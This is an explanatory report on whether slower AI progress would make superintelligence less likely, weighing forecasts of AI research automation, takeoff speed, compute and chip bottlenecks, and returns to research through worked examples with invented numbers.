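# Would slower AI progress make the arrival of superintelligence less likely?

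## What exactly is being asked?

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some forecasters expect it within a year or two of AI becoming able to carry out AI research without human help. Their reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) explains the idea that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as roughly years of advances compressed into months or less.

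A common reply is that AI will improve more slowly than these forecasts assume, so superintelligence is less likely. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, ten speakers argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, that general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond deep learning, and that an AI catastrophe is therefore "not imminent or credible". Only one speaker argues that bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. The ten speakers' conclusion conflates when a catastrophe would happen with whether it would happen at all. A decade of slow progress is much better evidence that a catastrophe is not imminent than that it will never happen.

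### Milestones, takeoff and the feedback loop

Forecasters break the road to superintelligence into milestones. A detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues. It has four that matter here:

- Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simulation has a stricter test: on 5% of the company's computing power, an AC dropped into the present day must match the output of the whole human coding staff working without AI.
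- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Coding skill is not enough for this. A SAR also needs what the field calls research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results.
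- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
- ASI. The simulation requires a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

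A timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach one of these milestones. Takeoff is the period from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence, roughly from SAR to ASI, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. This report counts a takeoff of about two years or less as a rapid move to superintelligence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two other well-known definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades or more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles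 within a single year. A two-year takeoff is thus moderate by Bostrom's definition, but if it happened inside a laboratory, before anyone deployed the results, it might not show up in economic figures until it was over. Sarma and colleagues also stress that timeline and takeoff are separate questions. Someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect a gradual takeoff after it.

Forecasters use effective compute to put progress on a single scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms (Anthropic has called these gains "compute multipliers"). If a company trains its next model with four times the computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

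The feedback loop works through algorithms. Better AI does more and better research, which finds compute multipliers sooner. These make the next model more capable on the same hardware, and that model does better research again. But ideas get harder to find, so each new multiplier takes more work than the last, and researchers need computation as well as labor to test their ideas. Cotra illustrates the effect of needing computation with a simple model in which labor and computation for experiments matter about equally. In that model, the labor uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work because of AI, has to be the square of the speedup it produces in algorithms. To find compute multipliers three times as fast, researchers would have to work nine times as fast.

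Very roughly, the loop speeds up if each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before, and dies out if not. Nobody knows which will happen. Runs of the AI Futures Model range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more hardware is available.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that slower progress makes superintelligence less likely could mean that superintelligence is less likely to arrive by a given date, that a rapid move to superintelligence is less likely whenever that move begins, or that superintelligence is less likely ever to arrive. The claim is more plausible in some of these readings than in others.

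Slower AI progress would almost trivially make superintelligence less likely to arrive by a given date, and hardly anyone disputes this. If the same amount of progress is needed but it happens more slowly, superintelligence arrives later, so some of the probability shifts from before the date to after it. However, slow progress so far does not guarantee slow progress to come, and the probability of arrival within forty years would fall much less than the probability of arrival within two.

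Whether the move to superintelligence would be rapid is a separate question, because the definition of takeoff does not link its length to the year it starts. In the AI Futures Model, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs, so slow progress now would suggest a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, is not sure this is right. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so much hardware would have accumulated by then. Both arguments are about how AI research works, and a delay alone would not show which is correct.

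The inference from slower progress to a lower probability is weakest when the question is whether superintelligence will ever arrive. Slow progress lowers that probability only if it reveals a permanent barrier, or if the extra years allow something else to prevent superintelligence for good, such as a permanent ban or the collapse of the industry. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reviews the case for scepticism with some sympathy but concludes that the sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Some prominent views also hardly depend on a date. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by a research institute known for its warnings about superintelligence, declines to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but says only that the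 institute would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. A few years of disappointing progress would do little to contradict that view.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then about 65%. If slower progress cuts the annual chance to 5%, the ten-year figure drops to 40%, but the fifty-year figure only drops from above 99% to 92%. Over an unlimited future the cut makes no difference, because both figures approach 100%. Slower progress creates a real chance that superintelligence never arrives only if the annual chance falls towards zero and stays there, and one would need a reason to believe that it does.

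### Slower than what?

"Slower than expected" means little unless we know whose expectation it was, when they wrote it, and which milestone it was about. In the summer of 2025, AI fell behind one forecast and far ahead of another within a few weeks. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others had published that April, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of the year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). That July, AI also achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Williams recalls that a group of superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025.

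*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its authors thought most likely. Scott Alexander, one of them, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", and the authors' own median dates were later than the one in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that doesn't by itself show that progress was slower than the authors expected. The results also varied by measure, with OpenAI's revenue slightly ahead of the prediction and the speedup of research well behind it.

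The same forecasters can give two different baselines within a year. With median settings, the model that Kokotajlo and Lifland's group used in April 2025 put a superhuman coder, an early and stricter version of the AC, in 2027 or 2028. The model the group released in December put it around 2032. A superhuman coder that arrived in 2030 would therefore be later than the April forecast but earlier than the December one. The choice of milestone can matter even more. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which many readers would take to mean the same thing.

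Evidence from late 2026 shows AI progressing faster than most forecasts predicted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Slower progress is therefore a real possibility, but it does not describe the present.

### The argument as a product

One can write the forecast of a rapid move that starts by 2030 as a product of three probabilities:

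P(AI automates AI research by 2030)
× P(the feedback is strong enough for a rapid move, given that automation)
× P(nobody deliberately halts the process, given both)

For short, these are the automation factor, the feedback factor and the no-halt factor. Most of the ways such a forecast can fail fall under one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks a rapid move is near, lists several in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: the companies could stop or governments could stop them, the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than people expect. A deliberate stop lowers the no-halt factor if it comes after automation and the automation factor if it comes before. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so anyone who uses their number still has to allow for the possibility of a slowdown.

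With invented values of 0.6 for automation, 0.5 for feedback and 0.8 for no halt, the product is 0.24. If news of slower progress cuts the automation factor to 0.3, the new product depends on how the news affects the feedback factor.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Automation by 2030 | Feedback | No halt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Slower progress, feedback unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
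| Slower progress as a sign of weak feedback | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.084 |
| Slower progress, with delay strengthening the feedback | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.156 |

The factors are not independent, so a change to the automation factor may require changes to the others. Halving it alone gives 0.12. But if progress is slow because good ideas have become very hard to find, automated researchers will have the same difficulty, and the feedback factor should fall too. If hardware keeps accumulating while algorithms lag, the feedback may be stronger when it starts. Depending on why progress is slow, the forecast can be 0.084 or nearly twice that.

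The no-halt factor may not stay at 0.8 either. Smith describes a current debate over whether to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately slowing or pausing AI progress. Extra years would give governments more time to arrange a slowdown or pause, but slow progress might also remove their reason to try.

The invented 0.5 for feedback is not far from one serious estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fitted a model of AI research to data on recent progress and ran it many times with different plausible inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration with computing power and human labor held fixed, occurred in 49% of the runs. This is not quite the same event, because a self-sustaining acceleration could still take more than two years to reach superintelligence, and growing hardware could make possible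 a rapid move that software alone could not.

In the table, slower progress lowers the product in every row. With the automation factor at 0.3, the product would return to 0.24 only if the feedback factor were 1.0, a certainty. The feedback factor alone, before any allowance for a halt, is the probability of a rapid move once AI has automated its own research, and it falls in one row and rises in another. The product does not measure the probability that superintelligence ever arrives. It leaves out slower takeoffs, and most of the 0.3 lost from the automation factor has moved to 2031 or later, unless there is some reason to think that automation will never come.

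## How could slower progress prevent a rapid move to superintelligence?

If slower progress only shifted the automation of AI research from 2030 to 2031, it would delay a rapid move to superintelligence without preventing it. Slower progress could prevent one only if conditions for AI research were worse after 2030 than before. Several forecasters think they will be, an argument often summarized as "this decade or bust". AI has improved quickly because companies have kept adding computing power, money, electricity and staff at rates that cannot last. A rapid move can follow if AI automates AI research while these inputs are still growing fast, but if the growth ends first, the annual chance of reaching automation drops and the wait could last decades.

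### Gains that companies can make only once

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the slogan in June 2024 as the heading of an addendum to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had once been sceptical of short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could fully do his friends' jobs, including that of an AI researcher. Nobody knew what AGI would take, so giving one decade a large share of the probability seemed arbitrary to him. He later decided that the uncertainty was about how much effective compute AGI takes, so a forecaster should spread the probability over factors of ten of effective compute rather than over years. A decade in which effective compute grows by ten factors of ten then deserves far more of the probability than a decade in which it grows by two.

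Aschenbrenner estimated that the industry would cover about five factors of ten in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the trend of denser and cheaper chips, had delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best. But he thought that most sources of this growth would run out. People had once thought a million dollars an outrageous price for a model, and he expected computing clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2% a year. Chip designers could not repeat the large gains they had made by specialising their chips for AI. Research teams could not keep growing either, because most of the best technical graduates would already be working on AI. He was least sure about algorithms, where he expected slower progress but probably no hard limit.

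He accepted that people could disagree about the median date for AGI, depending on how hard they think AGI is, but he put the single most likely year late in this decade. He wrote that if the scale-up did not produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out".

Some people inside AI companies reasoned similarly. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, they called their timelines bimodal, with one peak during the scale-up and another many years later. The commentary calls this a little overstated but accepts the reasoning behind it.

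### Chips, power and people after 2028

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, gives a more recent and more detailed version in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which it revised in autumn 2026. The compute available for training and running AI is tripling every year, and 80,000 Hours expects this to continue until at least 2028. It expects problems after that, mainly with chips.

Taiwan's TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips. So far it has met demand by giving AI a larger share of its most advanced production, which used to go mostly into mobile phones. AI chips now take up around half of that production. Once that share doubles, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, even at full capacity, might support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips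 also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by roughly 50% a year.

If compute grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a ninefold increase would take almost five and a half years rather than two. 80,000 Hours expects a milder effect on AI progress as a whole, with two years' worth of progress taking three to five years. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it might take five to seven. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping a steady pace requires more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000.

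Electricity is a softer limit. At current sales, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. The United States could build the power plants, but this takes time and regulators might block some. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, though, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. More investment might also raise the limit on chips. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, and an AI industry with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more.

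80,000 Hours concludes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research does not arrive before 2028–2032, its chance of arriving in any given year drops substantially. Very roughly, the article gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, 30% to a medium one in which this happens before 2036, and 30% to everything else. Its author says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so only the general shape of the forecast is useful.

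Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, also expects a slowdown, but its argument starts with how investors behave. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will fund a smaller increase first and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Larger increases also take longer. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a very large one, or the power plant to run it, takes two to three. Once a laboratory wants about $300 billion worth of compute, Epoch AI thinks someone will have to build a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

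Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to these lead times. When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of about 67 times, or 1.8 factors of ten, so an extra year for each factor would move the date from 2030 only to about 2032, not 2035. Epoch AI gets the later date because it lets the delays accumulate as compute grows. The article also gives two sizes for the delay, a year per tenfold increase and, near the end, 8 months. Its list of lead times fits the longer figure better, since they rise from half a year to more than four years over roughly three factors of ten.

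The leading companies could keep increasing their training compute quickly for a while even if growth in the world's total compute slows on this schedule. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company that went from an eighth of the world's compute to half would have four times as much even if the total stayed the same, but it could do this only once, and its rivals could not all do the same. Companies can also move compute from other uses into training, which Epoch AI thinks could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

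### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold at which AI automates AI research is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 factors of ten of effective compute. If effective compute grows by two factors of ten a year for four years, it covers 8 of the 12, so the chance of crossing the threshold is 67%. If it grows by one factor of ten a year over the same period, it covers 4 of the 12, and the chance is 33%.

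Now suppose that the industry still hasn't crossed the threshold after four years, and that growth falls to half a factor a year because chips, power and researchers have become scarce. After the fast run, 4 factors remain, so the chance of crossing in the next year is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. After the slow run, 8 factors remain, so the chance is 0.5/8, or 6.25%.

| All numbers invented | Fast run | Slow run |
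|---|---|---|
| Factors of ten per year, years 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of crossing within four years | 67% | 33% |
| Chance in year 5 if the earlier growth had continued | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance in year 5 with growth at 0.5 a year | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Chance of crossing within ten years | 92% | 58% |
| Years needed to cover the remaining range | 8 | 16 |

In this example, slower progress delays superintelligence because the industry adds less compute while growth is easy, which leaves more to add when growth is hard. The industry still reaches the threshold eventually, by year 12 in the fast run and year 20 in the slow one, because the example assumes that the threshold lies within 12 tenfold increases in compute. The possibility that no amount of compute would be enough has to be added separately.

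At least one real forecast has a similar shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If each date means the end of the year, his numbers imply an annual chance of about 6% from 2028 onwards and at least twice that before. One reason he gives for why AGI might come late is a worldwide compute bottleneck in about 2028, which would matter more than he expects if algorithmic progress depended heavily on compute.

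Even if AI takes over building its own successors just before progress slows, a rapid move to superintelligence might not follow. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI reaches this stage, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), between 2028 and 2032 but does not take off for a long time. AI of the current kind reasons much faster than people, but it learns deep new skills only when the next model is trained, which takes weeks to months. Most of that time goes on computation, so removing humans from the process saves little. A thousand times more compute would help, but in this scenario the growth of compute slows just as AI becomes able to use it.

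The post then estimates how long it would take to get around this obstacle by building more industry. In the post's scenario, AI makes robots generally useful by 2030–2034, and existing factories convert to making them by 2034–2039. If the robot industry then doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and can produce a thousand times more compute by 2044–2050. In this scenario, the automation factor in the previous section's product is high and the feedback factor is low.

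These dates are an upper bound. In the comments, the post's author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, because somebody could at any time invent AI that learns faster, and enough hardware to scale it up already exists. Some readers doubted there would be a slowdown. One expected TSMC to learn from its current shortage of factory space and build more in time, and expected Google and Chinese companies to fill any gap. The author replied that lithography machines are the scarce item, which is also the limit 80,000 Hours worries about most.

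### If the threshold is near

The argument is much weaker if the threshold is near. If it lies somewhere in the next 3 factors of ten instead of the next 12, the fast run crosses it within 18 months and the slow run within three years, both before growth falls. Slower progress therefore delays the crossing by at most 18 months.

A forecaster who is unsure might put half the probability on the next 3 factors and spread the other half over all 12. The chance of crossing within four years is then 83% in the fast run and 67% in the slow run, so halving the pace lowers the chance by 17 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original example. If four years passed without a crossing, the forecaster would know that the threshold had not been near. The annual chance would then fall to 12.5% or 6.25%, as before.

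Recent evidence suggests that the threshold is near. In a securities filing in autumn 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. To meet that definition, capabilities must advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's automation of that research must be a plausible cause. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. AI that speeds up research is still some way short of AI that automates it, and nobody has measured how far. But 80,000 Hours made its drop in the annual chance conditional on a failure to build AI "capable of contributing to AI research", and AI that literally fits that description now exists.

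### How much of the progress came from compute?

The limits on chips and power matter only if AI progress slows when compute does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on this in December 2026 when he wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

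Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as much computation to train as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. 80,000 Hours equates 2 × 10²⁸ operations with about a thousand times the training of GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 was a chatbot that managed tasks of a few minutes, while the Claude models are agents that do a growing share of Anthropic's research. A less than tenfold increase in raw computation cannot plausibly explain all of that difference.

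The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with larger training runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models. He also expects a model trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to follow in 2027. The statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped scaling up.

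Some of Kaplan's other data also support his main claim. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithmic progress, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. If that is right, AI would still improve at more than half its present pace even if training runs stopped growing, as long as nothing else changed.

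Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers still need it to test new algorithms. His figures therefore weaken the claim that progress needs ever larger training runs much more than they weaken the claim that it needs ever more experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on this with a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

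pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute too, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of a slowdown's effect. Tripling research compute in a year raises the pace of software progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.64, while increasing it by half raises the pace by a factor of only 1.2. To make up the difference, a company would need about 1.8 times as much research labor as it would otherwise have had, and that multiple would itself grow 1.8-fold every following year. No company could hire people that fast for long, but AI might supply the labor. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's staff, when surveyed,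 estimated that AI sped up coding by 1.25 times and, seven months later, by 4 times. Coding is only one part of research, but growth this fast could more than make up for a shortage of chips.

Compute can also affect algorithmic progress, because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to describe a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stop growing, developers never get most of the benefit of a technique like this. One commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* thinks that more than 90% of algorithmic progress follows from greater compute in this way.

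Davidson agrees that the effect exists but expects it to be small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress by comparing each new model with one from a few months or a year before, and training runs do not grow much in that time. In his example, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds its new algorithms about 3 times as efficient as the old ones. If it had tested them at the old scale, they would still have been 2.5 times as efficient. The effect could be much larger if companies measured over many years and many factors of ten in training compute, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

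It is also unclear whether the algorithmic gains can continue. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* points out that companies gained about two years of extra progress this way without increasing compute any faster than before. But the gains came from devoting a growing share of training compute to reinforcement learning, and that share cannot exceed 100%. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

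By at least one measure, AI progress has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Improvement on tests of what the models can do has not sped up as much, so it is unclear how much the faster fall in loss matters. It does fit a pattern that 80,000 Hours describes, in which researchers find a new driver of progress every one or two years, usually as an old one fades. 80,000 Hours expects this to continue as long as compute and research talent keep growing, which depends partly on the supply of chips.

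Informed people have not settled this. Alexander prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because the earlier dates seem to depend on a multi-step argument that compute bottlenecks will not slow algorithmic progress. He writes that he cannot entirely follow that argument.

### What a collapse of investment would do

Companies must pay for compute for both training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. According to 80,000 Hours, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta are already spending tens of billions on clusters that could train a model in 2028 with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, more than the Apollo or Manhattan projects and comparable to railroad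 investment during the industrial revolution.

To pay for that, AI has to earn far more than it does now. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year. That revenue has grown by a factor of 5.5 so far in 2026, and if it keeps growing at close to that rate, it could soon pay for the next round of chips. In the sceptical case 80,000 Hours outlines, AI automates tasks whose answers are easy to check but remains poor at long, messy ones. Revenue then stops growing, free models catch up with paid ones, profit margins shrink and investment becomes much harder to raise.

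Disappointing progress might also scare investors off earlier than in the invented example, where growth fell after four years in both runs. Growth in the slow run could then fall sooner, as well as being slower from the start. If it fell from one factor a year to half a factor after two years, the industry would cover 3 factors in four years instead of 4, and the chance of crossing the threshold would be 25% instead of 33%.

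Investment could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a global recession, another pandemic or a war between great powers (80,000 Hours, 2025). The most damaging event would be a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave this a 25% chance of happening before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips. Companies could still use the chips they had, and 80,000 Hours thinks new factories in the United States might restore some supply within a couple of years. A war could even increase spending on AI if governments hoped AI would give them an advantage.

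Unlike a shortage of lithography machines, a financial crash leaves the one-time gains for later. Suppose a crash interrupts the fast run after two years, and growth drops from two factors a year to half a factor a year for the next two years. The industry then covers 5 factors in four years instead of 8, and the chance of crossing the threshold in that time falls from 67% to 42%. But companies can still build the clusters, factories and power plants they postponed. If investment recovers and growth returns to two factors a year, the annual chance of crossing rises from about 7% during the slump to 29% in the first year of the recovery.

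## Does it matter why progress is slow?

A financial crash, a shortage of chips and a run of failed experiments could each halve the pace of AI progress. All three would delay the automation of AI research, but their later effects would differ because only some causes of slow progress also weaken the feedback loop.

Progress might be slow because companies add researchers and computing power more slowly than forecasters expected. Each unit of research would still achieve as much as before, so the automation of AI research would come later, but the feedback loop of AI improving AI could be just as strong. It matters which input is scarce, though, because automated researchers can make up for a shortage of human researchers but not a shortage of chips.

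Progress might instead be slow because research yields less than expected. Companies hire and build on schedule, but people and automated researchers must do more work to find each improvement. This kind of slowness lowers both the automation factor and the feedback factor.

AI might also improve on schedule, but automating research might take a much better AI than the forecaster assumed. Automation would then come later, but we would learn little about the strength of the loop. If superintelligence also requires more capability than assumed, the takeoff will last longer too, since a loop of the same strength has to produce more improvement.

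Finally, progress might be slow because an idea is missing, such as a way for AI to learn deep new skills without retraining. Improving existing methods would then never quite be enough, and the date of automation would depend on when somebody had the idea. Hardware might accumulate in the meantime.

A forecaster can partly tell these cases apart. Payrolls and chip purchases show how fast inputs are growing. If inputs grew as planned but efficiency did not, research is yielding less. If both grew as planned and AI still can't do the research, either the goal is further away or an idea is missing, and forecasters may not be able to tell which until somebody finds the idea.

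### When software progress sustains itself

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, and both Tadepalli and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, apply it to AI. If A is software efficiency and R is research input, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same amount of research produces half as much growth once efficiency has doubled. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as much research.

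While people do the research, R depends on how fast companies hire. Suppose that A and R both grow at steady rates. The two terms on the right must then cancel out, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. Rearranging this gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

In words, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

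Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth gets faster as efficiency rises, which leads to a software explosion. If r is below 1, growth slows with every improvement.

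For example, suppose a forecaster expects software efficiency to triple every year while research inputs grow about 2.5-fold. As continuous rates (the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples), these are 1.10 and 0.90, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 1.22. But efficiency only doubles each year, a rate of 0.69. If inputs still grew at 0.90, r is 0.77 and there will be no software explosion. If inputs grew at only 0.57, or about 1.8-fold a year, r is still 1.22 and the loop is as strong as the forecaster thought.

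| Case (all numbers invented) | Growth of efficiency | Growth of inputs | r | Each doubling after automation takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 12% less time than the last |
| Research yields less | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 23% more time than the last |
| Inputs grow more slowly | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 12% less time than the last |

The last column assumes that λ is 1. If the first doubling after automation takes a month, a loop with an r of 1.22 would in theory double infinitely many times within about eight and a half months. With an r of 0.77, each doubling would take longer than the last, but there would still be nine in the first two years, a gain of about 500-fold. A loop whose doublings slow down could therefore still lead to superintelligence quickly, if a 500-fold gain was enough to reach it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software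 Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a similar example, in which an r of 0.7 leads to a 30-fold gain in a little under a year.

Nobody expects efficiency to become literally infinite, and Ord explains one reason why it wouldn't. Going round the loop once, from one AI to its improved successor, takes time, which he calls the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, AI can go round the loop only finitely many times in a year. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but efficiency can't become infinite by any particular date. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would climb from its human-speed rate to a much higher machine-speed rate, stay there for a while and then level off.

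A rapid move to superintelligence does not require infinite growth, or even growth that keeps accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Measuring the returns

The formula for r assumes steady growth, so it is unreliable during a slowdown. If companies cut the growth of their research inputs from 0.90 to 0.57, efficiency would keep growing at 1.10 at first because existing staff would still be working. Dividing 1.10 by 0.57 gives 1.93, although the true r would still be 1.22. With λ equal to 1, the ratio would still be about 1.4 two years later. A forecaster who measured r soon after a hiring freeze would therefore greatly overestimate the loop's strength, while one who measured it soon after a hiring boom would underestimate it.

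Another assumption is that people did nearly all the research in the period measured, so staff numbers are a fair measure of input. That was reasonable for most of the past decade but is less so now that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. If AI has been adding to the research, input has grown faster than staff numbers, and the ratio overestimates r.

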